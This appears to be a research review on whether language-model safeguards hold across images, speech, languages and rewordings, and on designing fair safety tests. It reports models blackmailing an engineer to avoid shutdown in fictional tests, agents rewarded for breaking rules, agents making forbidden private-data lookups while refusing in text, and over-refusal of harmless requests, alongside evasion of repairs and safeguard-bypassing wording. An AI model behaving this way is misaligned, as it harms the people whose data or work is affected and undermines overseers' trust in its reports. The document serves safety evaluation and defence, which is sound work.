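Those benchmarks would expose a model that refuses everything. For example, an earlier fine-tuning method matched *MMAligner*'s refusal rates, but its scores fell sharply because it refused many ordinary questions. The benchmarks are less suited to detecting extra refusals of harmless requests that sound risky, such as a question about storing household chemicals shown with a photograph of the bottles. These refusals are worth checking for because LLaVA-1.5's refusals on VLGuard rose from 8.42% to 100%, although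 the classifier had judged 94.80% of its original answers harmless. Either the classifier was too lenient or the repair replaced many acceptable answers with refusals.

Someone with access to a model's weights can partly undo the repair. When the researchers pushed activations back out of the boundary during use, up to 30% of a model's outputs were coherent and harmful, compared with at most 5% when they could alter only the image. *MMAligner* also leaves out visual dangers that have no equivalent in text.

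### Steering with directions from text

D'Incà and colleagues change a model's activations while it runs and leave its weights alone. Their method, MARS, needs harmful examples only as text. It works at a single layer, which it selects using text examples:

1. It subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured images, which removes the offset that all pictures share.
2. It measures how far the result lies along the refusal direction, d̂, that the researchers calculated from text.
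3. If that value is zero or negative, it does nothing.
4. If the value is positive, it adds r·d̂ to the activation, where r is the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text and one for answered text.

The formula multiplies by the value from step 2 and then divides by it, so the value cancels out. An input barely on the refusal side can therefore get as large a push as one far into it, even though the researchers describe the strength of the push as adaptive and r does vary from one input to another. The method works like a switch, and a harmless picture that falls just over the line may trigger a refusal.

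The researchers asked five models to caption safe and unsafe pictures and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. They also tested the models on MMMU, a set of questions about pictures from many academic subjects.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused: before (%) | After (%) | Safe pictures refused: before (%) | After (%) | MMMU score: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
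| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50.8 | 38.2 |

Steering made the models stricter, and it also helped Qwen3-VL tell unsafe pictures from safe ones. By the formulas from the blank-image experiments, Qwen3-VL's separation of the two rose from about 2.0 to 2.8, although the first figure is rough because the starting rate was as low as 0.1%. Gemma 3's separation hardly changed, so its gain came mostly from a lower threshold.

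One check for over-refusal isn't enough. After steering, Qwen3.5 refused almost none of the safe pictures but lost a quarter of its MMMU score. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the loss to over-refusal. If they are right, the captioning test missed almost all of it. Captioning is also an unusual test of safety, because describing a violent photograph can be legitimate, for example when the user is blind.

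The same text direction raised refusals of unsafe videos paired with innocent questions from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL 3.5.

### Transferring safety awareness from text

Xiao and colleagues aimed at requests in which the typed words are harmless and the picture changes what a good answer would be. Their method, SRT, also adds a vector to a model's activations, but training adjusts the vector while the model stays fixed. It starts from the difference between harmful text that the model refuses and risky picture requests that it answers. Training then pursues four goals:

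- On risky requests, the vector should affect the later layers tied to refusal at least as much as the starting vector did.
- On risky requests, it should also raise the probability of a refusal at least as much.
- On harmless requests, it should disturb those layers as little as possible.
- On harmless requests, it should also change the probabilities of the next word as little as possible.

The table shows unsafe answers on SIUO. For HoliSafe requests that pair safe text with an unsafe picture, it shows the share of answers in which a keyword search found no refusal.

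| Model | SIUO unsafe: before (%) | After (%) | HoliSafe not refused: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.70 | 19.76 | 92.48 | 64.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.86 | 23.35 | 96.70 | 64.57 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.67 | 41.31 | 92.17 | 59.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.05 | 31.13 | 99.79 | 90.73 |

A safe answer to a SIUO request is often helpful advice that takes account of the picture, so it isn't enough for a model to refuse more often. With SRT, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18% to 69.88%. Among its safe answers, the share that were helpful rose from about seven in ten to nearly nine in ten, which is good evidence that SRT did not just make the model refuse. For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose by a similar amount, from 41.32% to 69.70%.

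Some of the other results are weaker evidence because they come from benchmarks that also supplied training data. The most striking is a fall in Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers on VLSBench from 34.09% to 1.47%, but the harmful training data were 300 VLSBench requests. The harmless training data were all 217 questions of MM-Vet, which the researchers then used to show that the model remained useful. Two tests that were not used in training are better evidence that it did. Qwen3-VL-8B's score changed from 2,390 to 2,389 on one and from 95.1 to 94.0 on the other.

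The vector's results before training show what the harmless examples contribute. On Gemma-3-12B, the untrained vector cut unsafe SIUO answers to 11.37%, further than the finished version did, but it lowered the MM-Vet score from 62.8 to 56.0, compared with 62.3 for the finished version. SRT also depends on the model reliably refusing harmful requests in text, because the vector comes from those refusals. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had failed to refuse about three-quarters or more of the HoliSafe requests with unsafe text, which may be why it improved so little when only the picture was unsafe.

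### Aligning at the layer where languages meet

To make safeguards work across languages, Yang and colleagues built LASA, a repair that uses the middle layer where activations group by meaning. They first trained a small classifier, with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, to judge from that layer whether a request is harmful. Then they trained the model to write its answer with the classifier's score as an extra input. All the training data were in English, Chinese and Korean, so any improvement in Swahili or Bengali comes from transfer.

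The table compares LASA with the best of the existing training methods that the researchers tested on the same three languages. It shows the rate of harmful answers, averaged over two sets of requests. The overall average covers ten languages.

| Model | Training | Average (%) | English (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 24.7 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
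| Llama-3.1-8B | Best existing method | 4.4 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LASA | 2.8 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 18.8 | 6.5 | 39.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Best existing method | 7.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LASA | 4.1 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 19.0 |

Ordinary safety training in three languages accounts for most of Llama's improvement, removing 20.3 of the 21.9 points that LASA removed. This agrees with the earlier evidence that refusals often transfer widely between languages. LASA's distinctive contribution is in Swahili, where Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to half the requests after the best existing method. The choice of layer also mattered, since attaching Llama's classifier to the final layer gave an average rate of harmful answers of 8.0%, worse than the best existing method.

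LASA was less effective when the model had to work out an implied meaning. A middle layer can pass on only the meaning the model has worked out by that point. When requests used emojis close in meaning to the words they replaced, LASA cut harmful answers from 29% to 3%. When the emojis were less closely related to the words, it cut harmful answers from 33% to 11%, while one existing method reached 4%.

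Average scores on tests of knowledge, conversation and mathematics stayed level or rose slightly. As with *MMAligner*, these tests provide little evidence about how the model handles harmless requests that sound risky. The classifier has only two categories, harmful and harmless, so it cannot mark a request that deserves a careful answer instead of a refusal. The researchers say such requests are outside the scope of their work.

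### Teaching reasons or teaching examples

These repairs all depend on someone knowing which form is weak. Developers would prefer safety training that also works on forms nobody has tested, and one proposal is to teach a model why to behave well as well as what to do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, on fictional dilemmas in which a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

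Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that training on good responses cut blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical deliberation included cut it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas achieved as much as 85 million tokens of data resembling the test.

In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) taught models principles before examples. After pretraining, they trained the models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, a developer's account of how its model should behave, and then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The same examples can fit several rules, as in the toy classifier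 described earlier, and these results suggest that background documents can influence which rule a model learns.

Teaching a model reasons would not necessarily close a gap between input forms. In the toy classifier, it might increase a, the weight that refusal puts on meaning, but it would not obviously change r, how strongly the meaning registers in an unfamiliar form. A model that fails to recognize the gun in a picture can't apply its principles to it. Reasons seem more likely to help when a model recognizes the gun but proceeds anyway.

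Safety training without reasons can generalize too. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent on simulated workplace tasks in which breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on calls to an outside service, earned more reward than any permitted strategy. One version learned from the task reward alone. Another lost one point whenever it broke a rule, with no explanation and no demonstrations of good behaviour:

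reward = task reward − 1 if the agent broke a rule, and task reward otherwise.

Under a tight limit on outside calls, the penalised agent completed the task without a violation in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the original model and 25.0% for the agent trained on task reward alone. When the rules allowed more outside calls, it used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not simply become overcautious.

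Shen then placed one task, in which the rules about evidence changed partway through, in four new settings: warehouse operations, financial settlement, manufacturing quality and public services. Only the descriptions and tool names changed, and the right behaviour stayed the same, so these versions resemble matched pairs. The penalised agent finished the task every time, and its rate of safe completion was 12.5 to 50.0 percentage points higher than that of the agent trained on task reward alone. The difference is this large partly because training on task reward alone had taught the other agent to break rules.

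None of these experiments moved a request from text into speech or a picture. To test whether including reasons in refusals helps a model apply its safeguards to other forms of input, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same English refusals, adding reasons for only one copy. They would then compare the copies on matched harmful and harmless requests in other languages, speech and pictures. They would also have to match the length of the two training sets, since explanations add text.

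### Rewriting the request as plain text

Another approach leaves the model alone and changes what it receives. Broomfield and colleagues proposed a guardrail that turns an unusual input into the form that safety training covers best:

1. A model rewrites the request, including any images, as a plain English instruction.
2. The protected model answers the rewritten version.
3. If that answer is a refusal, the user receives the refusal. If not, the protected model answers the original input.

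They tested it on GPT-4o with the two kinds of multi-image input that had most often led the model to give harmful answers. GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the answering. They compared the method with NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that uses a language model to moderate conversations.

| System | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44 | 13 |
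| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7 | 42 |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6 | 17 |

Rewriting blocked about as many harmful answers as NeMo but refused far fewer harmless requests. The harmless set had only 90 instructions, each presented in two image forms, so the four-point rise in refusals over GPT-4o alone is uncertain. The guardrail is also slower and more expensive, because a harmless request needs three model calls instead of one.

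Because the model refuses if either version triggers a refusal, the guardrail can only add refusals. It would not help when Qwen3-VL-2B refuses a harmless question only because a blank image came with it. The rewritten question might pass, but the model would then receive the original with the image and refuse. Having the model answer the rewritten version would solve this, but the answer might miss details that the rewriter left out.

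Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the protected model. A short calculation shows why. As before, u is the share of harmful requests that the model understands, and h the share of those that it answers with harmful help. Of the requests it would help with, let q be the share that the rewriter reads correctly, and p the share of correctly rewritten ones that the model refuses in plain English. Then

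harmful compliance = u · h · (1 − q·p).

Suppose u is 0.9 and h is 0.3, so the unprotected model gives harmful help with 27% of requests. If p is 0.95 and the rewriter reads 95% of the requests correctly, the rate falls to 2.6%. If the rewriter reads only 20% of them correctly, the rate is still 21.9%, because reliably refusing harmful requests in plain English does little when the rewritten version misstates what the user asked.

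One advantage of using the same model to rewrite and answer requests is that if it cannot read a request when rewriting it, it often could not have helped with it anyway. Bin Safi's results with Arabizi suggest a second advantage, since a model that recovers meaning only when asked to may understand a request better when rewriting it than when answering it.

Sometimes the words alone don't show that a request is risky. When the child asks how to change a light bulb, the only sign of risk is that the speaker sounds like a child, so a rewriter would have to note that along with the transcript.

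### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter must meet the same requirement as a rewriter. Filtering is often easier when the filter checks the output, as in the encoding experiments by Maskey and colleagues, because a model can read input in an unusual form and still answer in plain language.

Output filters also look better when measured by harm instead of refusal. *MMAligner* describes external guardrails as giving limited protection, and MLLM-Protector, which checks and corrects a model's answers, reached an average refusal rate of only 62% on MM-SafetyBench. But Llama Guard Vision judged an average of 98.3% of the resulting answers harmless, compared with 77.4% without a defence and nearly 100% with *MMAligner*. The refusal rate was lower because the filter left many harmless answers in place. MLLM-Protector also reduced the model's general ability less than most other guardrails did,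 since it acts only when it finds a problem.

An output filter still fails if it lacks the information that shows an answer is dangerous. ECSO asks a model to check its own answer without the picture and write a new one if the first was unsafe. When D'Incà and colleagues tested it on HADES, a set of harmful pictures paired with unsafe instructions, it barely changed the refusal rates of four of the five models. InternVL 3.5, for example, went from 16.7% to 16.8%. The researchers attribute this to the missing picture, but the same check raised Molmo2's refusal rate from 17.2% to 73.2%, so models must also differ in how well they judge their own answers. Still, a check of the text alone could not detect the danger in general advice on changing the parts of "this device" when only the picture shows that the device is a gun.

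Developers also have to recheck a filter whenever they replace the model behind it. Suppose a filter can read 60% of requests in some language, including the 50% that the current model can read. The filter can then check every request the model can read. If a new model can read 90% of requests, including all those the filter can read, then 30% of all requests will be readable to the model but not to the filter, even though the filter works as well as before.

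## What does a safety score from plain-language prompts show?

A low rate of harmful compliance on plain-language prompts shows that a model usually handles requests typed that way safely. A developer can conclude that the model is safe in general only by also assuming that its safeguards work about as well on other input forms, and that people who want harmful help won't seek out the forms where the safeguards work worst. Studies of pictures, speech and other languages as inputs have found that safeguards stay effective across forms in some models but weaken badly in others, and a plain-language score doesn't show which kind a model is.

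### Average risk and deliberate choice

Let p(f) be the share of harmful requests that reach a model in form f, and r(f) the share of those requests that it answers with harmful help. The average risk is the sum over all forms:

average risk = Σ p(f) · r(f).

In this invented example, most harmful requests are plain text and a few rely on an image.

| Form | Share of harmful requests (%) | Failure rate (%) | Contribution to average risk (%) |
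|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Image | 5 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Both | 100 | | 1.95 |

A test that uses only plain text would give a failure rate of 1%, about half the true average. Only one harmful request in 20 uses images, but those requests account for just over half of the failures. Halving the failure rate for either plain text or images would lower the average by about half a percentage point, but a developer who looked only at the plain-text score would overlook the image failures.

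The average failure rate describes people who don't choose a form for its weaknesses. Someone who knows that safeguards fail more often on images will send an image every time, and the safeguards will fail on 20% of those requests. Someone who doesn't know this can try each request in both forms and will get harmful help with 20% to 21% of them, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap. For both of these people, how common each form is in overall use doesn't affect the failure rate, so a weakness in a rarely used form matters as much as one in a common form.

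The shares can also change while the model stays the same. If word of the weakness spreads and images rise from 5% to 30% of harmful requests, the average risk rises from 1.95% to 6.7%. Developers may not know the shares, because harmful requests need not resemble ordinary traffic. Images might appear in 5% of all conversations but in a different share of harmful requests.

If a developer knows that harmful requests rarely come in forms other than plain text, a plain-text score puts an upper limit on the average failure rate. If 95% of harmful requests are in plain text and the model fails on 1% of those, its average failure rate is between 0.95%, if it never fails on the other forms, and 5.95%, if it always does. The score doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate for someone who chooses the form of their requests.

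### One request in five versions

Even within plain language, a single wording can miss many failures. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections, and prepared five versions of each:

- the standard English wording
- an English paraphrase
- a Chinese translation
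- a mixture of English and Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question in English

Chinese is a widely used language, so all of these except the mixture are plain-language prompts. The researchers prepared every version in advance, so each model received identical text and none had to translate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the models tested, judged whether each answer gave usable harmful help. Its judgments closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 185 answers, which included answers to Chinese and mixed requests.

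The table shows the percentage of the 370 requests that received harmful help. The average weights the five versions equally, and the last column counts a request if any of its versions received harmful help.

| Model | Standard English | Average of the five | Worst single version | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
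| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

No version was the worst for every model. Chinese had the highest unsafe rate for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase for GPT-4o, and standard English for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons, testing each altered version against standard English for each model. Only six showed a clear difference after a correction for the number of tests, and in five of those the altered version was safer. The exception was GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where 24 requests changed from a safe outcome to an unsafe one and two changed from unsafe to safe. Some real differences may have gone undetected, because few requests changed outcome in any one comparison.

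But the models failed on different requests in different versions. Depending on the model, between 5.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 13.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the 370 requests got a safe answer in standard English but harmful help in at least one other version. Counting only the requests each model handled safely in standard English, the range is about 6% to 15%.

The rate in standard English was therefore a reasonable guide to average risk. It was within about 1.2 points of the average across versions for three of the models, and above the average for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. But it greatly understated what a persistent person could get by trying all five versions. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 5.4% in standard English to 12.4% when all five versions were tried.

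Models can answer the same text differently each time, so some of the changes could have been chance. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that makes models choose their most likely words, which removes most of the randomness. They then sent the standard English version of every request five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but the judge's safety verdict never changed for either model. With 370 requests, this puts the rate of chance changes below about 1%. By comparison, the answer went from safe to unsafe in another version for 9.2% of requests with GPT-4o mini and 6.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Commercial products often allow more randomness, which would expose further failures.

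The check did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results are the hardest to interpret. About 14% of its answers in standard English were neither refusals nor harmful help, compared with 30% to 34% in the Chinese, mixed and indirect versions. No other model exceeded 19% in any version. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens and acknowledge that this can cut off an answer before anything usable appears. Some of the apparent changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety may therefore depend on where its answers were cut off. Its refusals fell from 71.4% in standard English to 58.6% in Chinese, but its harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Counting only refusals would have made the Chinese version look more dangerous.

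On average across the models, one version chosen at random revealed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five versions, and three versions revealed 85%. Standard English alone revealed about 58%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that testers plan for roughly three versions. However, the percentages are shares of the failures these five versions found, so a sixth version that exposed new failures would lower all of them. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the five are not a sample from any defined population of forms.

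The five versions are less varied than they look, because the same translation software helped produce the paraphrase, the Chinese version and the mixture. A language model wrote the indirect version, which exposed new failures in 1.1% to 4.6% of requests for the three models with published figures. The indirect version kept the original intent only 82.4% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for the other altered versions. Leaving out the versions with changed intent made little difference, and even for Gemini 2.5 Pro the total fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

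Rewording also led the models to refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 250 requests from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound risky. The models answered between 6% and 18% of them in standard English but refused them in another version. After rewording, DeepSeek-V3 switched to refusing 18.0% of the harmless requests, but switched to giving unsafe responses to only 6.2% of the harmful ones. The two sets cover different topics, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

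Changes in both directions suggest a problem other than a gap in coverage. If safeguards did not cover Chinese, for instance, a model should fail more often in Chinese overall, but Zhou and colleagues found this clearly in only one model. In their other results, the requests seem to sit close to the refusal threshold, where a small change in wording can switch a model between refusing and complying. A plain-language score can therefore miss failures even in a model whose safeguards work equally well, on average, in every form.

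### When an agent refuses and acts anyway

A tester who checks only a model's text replies can also miss failures. An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, such as a program that searches a database. It makes a tool call by writing a structured instruction that other software carries out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as agents in simulated workplaces, including a pharmaceutical company and a law practice. The requests were for invented private records that the agents were not supposed to retrieve, and most used wording designed to get past safeguards.

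The researchers used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls. They counted a text refusal only if the agent's final message declined the request and revealed none of the private data. The table compares a neutral system prompt with one that told the agent to check that each action was authorised. Each percentage comes from roughly 750 runs.

| Model | Forbidden call: neutral prompt (%) | Forbidden call: safety prompt (%) | Forbidden call and text refusal: neutral prompt (%) | Forbidden call and text refusal: safety prompt (%) |
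|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 21 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 7 | 4 |

Safety instructions made forbidden calls less common in every model, but 219 of about 4,500 runs still combined a forbidden call with a text refusal. This mismatch was greatest for GPT-5.2 under a third system prompt, which urged the agents to use their tools. GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79.3%) it had also made a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7.2%. Someone who read only the final messages would have counted the runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call as safe.

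The forbidden call comes before the final message, so some of these agents may have looked up a record, realised it was private and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira think this explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that 167 of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call. But an agent that recognised the problem after its first lookup and stopped would also make only one such call. The lookup may still breach someone's privacy, and if the call had deleted a file or sent a payment, refusing afterwards would not have undone it.

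The differences between models partly reflect how readily they use tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models made a forbidden call between 76% and 89% of the time. Claude's low overall rate of forbidden calls is still a real difference in behaviour, but it may not last in a product that requires frequent tool use.

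All the requests were in English text, so the experiment does not test whether safeguards cover other input forms. It is relevant to the risk formula because each failure rate, r(f), depends on which outputs the tester checks. An agent could have a low r(f) for plain text when judged by its messages and a high one when judged by its actions.

### What OpenAI and public benchmarks test

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for eight categories of difficult conversation, based on real use, and for four categories of disallowed request that combine text and images: hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave acceptable answers to between 97.5% and 99.9% of the requests with images, depending on the category. The card gives scores for help with violent and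 nonviolent crime in the conversation test, but not in the image test.

Sol scored 98.9% for self-harm with images and 94.5% in the difficult conversations, and it also scored higher with images for hate and extremism. These scores cannot show whether images weaken or strengthen the model's safeguards, because OpenAI built the conversation test around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and the two tests contain different requests rather than matched pairs.

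OpenAI also makes a forecast that resembles the average risk in the formula. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and uses an automated system to label policy violations. For Sol, it predicted that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on an earlier model, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

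Because the forecast draws on real conversations, it reflects how people word their typed requests, which a fixed set of test prompts may not. But it doesn't cover images or other media, because OpenAI excludes conversations that include them. It also covers replies to all users, most of whom presumably want nothing harmful, so the rate per reply can be very low even if the rate is high for the few people who look for a form of input where the safeguards are weak.

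OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a determined person could get from a model. In one test, an automated attacker makes up to n attempts to obtain harmful help, adapting to the model's replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This is similar to counting a request as failed if any of its five versions failed. OpenAI reports the results by number of attempts, not by input form. Other tests in the card score an agent's actions as well as its final reply, so they could detect the mismatch that Cartagena and Teixeira found.

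The Astra card also covers requests that combine text and images, on which Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the later GPT-6.1 Terra, again has separate sections for difficult prompts, agents' actions, images and prompts designed to get past safeguards. The GPT-5.6 card has no section on speech or on differences between languages. Some of its test conversations may be in languages other than English, but a combined score would hide a weakness in any one language.

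OpenAI runs most of these tests without the filters it places around its products. The scores therefore measure the model's own safeguards and may overstate the risk to the public. But filters can also have gaps, so a developer would need to test the full product with each form of input to know how much protection the filters add.

Public safety benchmarks also concentrate on text. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a survey of 210, the overwhelming majority of which evaluate what models write. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) calls existing evaluations fragmented because they often cover only one modality or one kind of threat. It tests seven models under one protocol that covers typed text, text with images, image generation and several languages. A common protocol helps readers find a model's weak areas, but it can isolate the effect of an input's form only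 where the same requests appear in every form.

### The case for plain-language tests

Plain-language tests are cheap, mainly because they need little preparation. Running a model many times can cost very little. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on roughly 17,500 runs. It costs more to translate requests, record speech or make pictures, then check that each version still has the same meaning. A small team may learn more from a large, carefully checked set of English requests than from a few poor translations.

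Typed requests also let testers compare almost any two models, including those that cannot accept images or audio. Models rarely misunderstand plain English, so testers can be more confident that a refusal is a response to the request itself. In Zhou and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the lowest failure rates both in standard English and across all five versions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from third place to last, so a ranking based on one wording can mislead even when it gets the safest models right.

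If most harmful requests arrive as plain text, a plain-language test covers most of them. When other forms make up 5% of harmful requests, they cause more than half of the failures only if their failure rate is over 19 times the plain-text rate. The invented example's ratio of 20 is just above that threshold. Real ratios can come close to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers 16 times as often in seven African languages as in English. For many models the ratio is much smaller, so improving safeguards for plain text would reduce average risk more than improving them for other forms.

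A poor plain-language score is also stronger evidence than a good one. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful help with 18.9% of the standard English requests. Anyone can type such requests, so its safeguards are inadequate however well it handles other forms. GPT-4o's rate of 5.4% looks much better, but a developer would still have to test other forms before relying on it.

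## How can a test separate unsafe behaviour from failure to understand?

If a tester sends harmful requests in two forms and compares the number of harmful answers, the result can overstate or understate the model's safety. A model that can't read one of the forms will look safe in that form, while a bad translation or an unreliable judge can make effective safeguards look weak. The table lists the steps of a test that guards against these errors.

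| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Send every request in both forms, as a matched pair | Mistaking a difference between requests for a difference between forms |
| Check that the new version keeps the original intent | Scoring the answer to a milder or unrelated request |
| Measure understanding separately from refusal | Counting confusion as safety |
| Send harmless requests in the same forms | Counting indiscriminate refusal as safety |
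| Repeat some of the runs | Mistaking random variation for an effect of form |
| Check the judge against people in each form | Mistaking the judge's errors for the model's |
| Compare the results request by request | Missing changes that cancel out in the totals |

### Building the pairs

People who can read both versions of a request should check that the versions ask for the same thing, but even a checked set can contain mistakes. Bin Safi had native or fluent speakers review the Arabic, Hindi and English requests, but a separate audit found 22 Arabic requests with the wrong identifiers and 26 Arabic paraphrases that had drifted from the original intent. Ten Hindi prompts contained the text of a refusal, and a shifted row had misaligned most of the harmless Hindi requests. A tester who missed these errors would have compared some requests with ones that asked for something different.

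Changing the form of a request often adds something else, such as a sentence telling the model that the text is encoded. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such additions separately in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to four open models in three versions: plain text, look-alike letters from another alphabet with added wording, and ordinary letters with the same added wording.

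Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain text, 83% with only the added wording, and 99% with the look-alike letters as well. Most of the rise therefore came from the wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 11%, 12% and 33%, so nearly all of the rise came from the letters. Without the wording-only version, a tester would have attributed the rise to the letters for both models.

### Checking understanding

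A check of understanding works best when it gives the model no chance to refuse. Bin Safi's multiple-choice test does this, but small models often favour some answer positions over others. Gemma-3-1B chose B in only two of 180 questions, although B was right about a quarter of the time. To control for this, Bin Safi asked each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time.

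Some models can't handle the multiple-choice format at all. To find them, Bin Safi included questions in which the right option was an exact copy of the text above it. Six of the 18 combinations of model and form failed this check, and Bin Safi discarded their results, which would otherwise have been mistaken for failures to read the text.

Harmless requests in the same form provide another check, because a model has less reason to refuse them. Among the ten models Bin Safi tested, those that responded on topic to more of the harmless Arabizi requests also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.96. The sample is small, but the result suggests that differences in how well the models read Arabizi explain much of the difference in their refusals.

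### Sending harmless requests in the same forms

Testing harmless requests also shows whether a model still distinguishes them from harmful ones. The table gives the refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues found for requests written with look-alike letters. The gap is the rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

| Model | Plain: harmful (%) | Plain: harmless (%) | Plain: gap | Altered: harmful (%) | Altered: harmless (%) | Altered: gap |
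|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

In the altered form, Llama refused nearly everything, while Qwen still answered most harmless requests. In a test with only harmful requests, all four models would have looked about equally safe in that form, and Mistral would have looked much safer than in plain text. Inability to read the text doesn't explain Llama's refusals, since all four models could decode between 88% and 98% of it. But with bold mathematical letters instead, Mistral refused every request and could decode none of them.

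Testing harmless requests can also reveal an improvement that testing only harmful ones would not. Between the first and last released post-training versions of Tülu 3, refusals of altered harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which alone looks like a slight decline in safety. But refusals of altered harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the gap between the two rates widened from 20 percentage points to 46. This gap is a simple measure, but it can also change when only the refusal threshold moves, which is why the blank-image experiments used signal detection.

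This control is still rare. Zhang and colleagues read 11 papers that altered the form of harmful requests, and only one also reported how often models wrongly flagged harmless requests in the altered form.

### Repeating runs and checking judges

Zhou and colleagues saw no change in safety verdicts when they repeated one set of requests, but other models and set-ups are less stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs, between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped, even with the models set to choose the most likely words. The flips nearly cancelled out in the totals, but they could still affect a comparison that depends on a few changed answers.

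Testing more requests usually adds more precision than repeating the same ones. In Jordan's data for Opus 5, running 60 requests once each per condition gave a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. Running ten requests ten times each gave a larger margin of 19.4 points, despite using 100 runs. Repeated runs of one request are not independent evidence, so a tester should combine them into one result per request, using the same rule and number of runs for both forms of the request.

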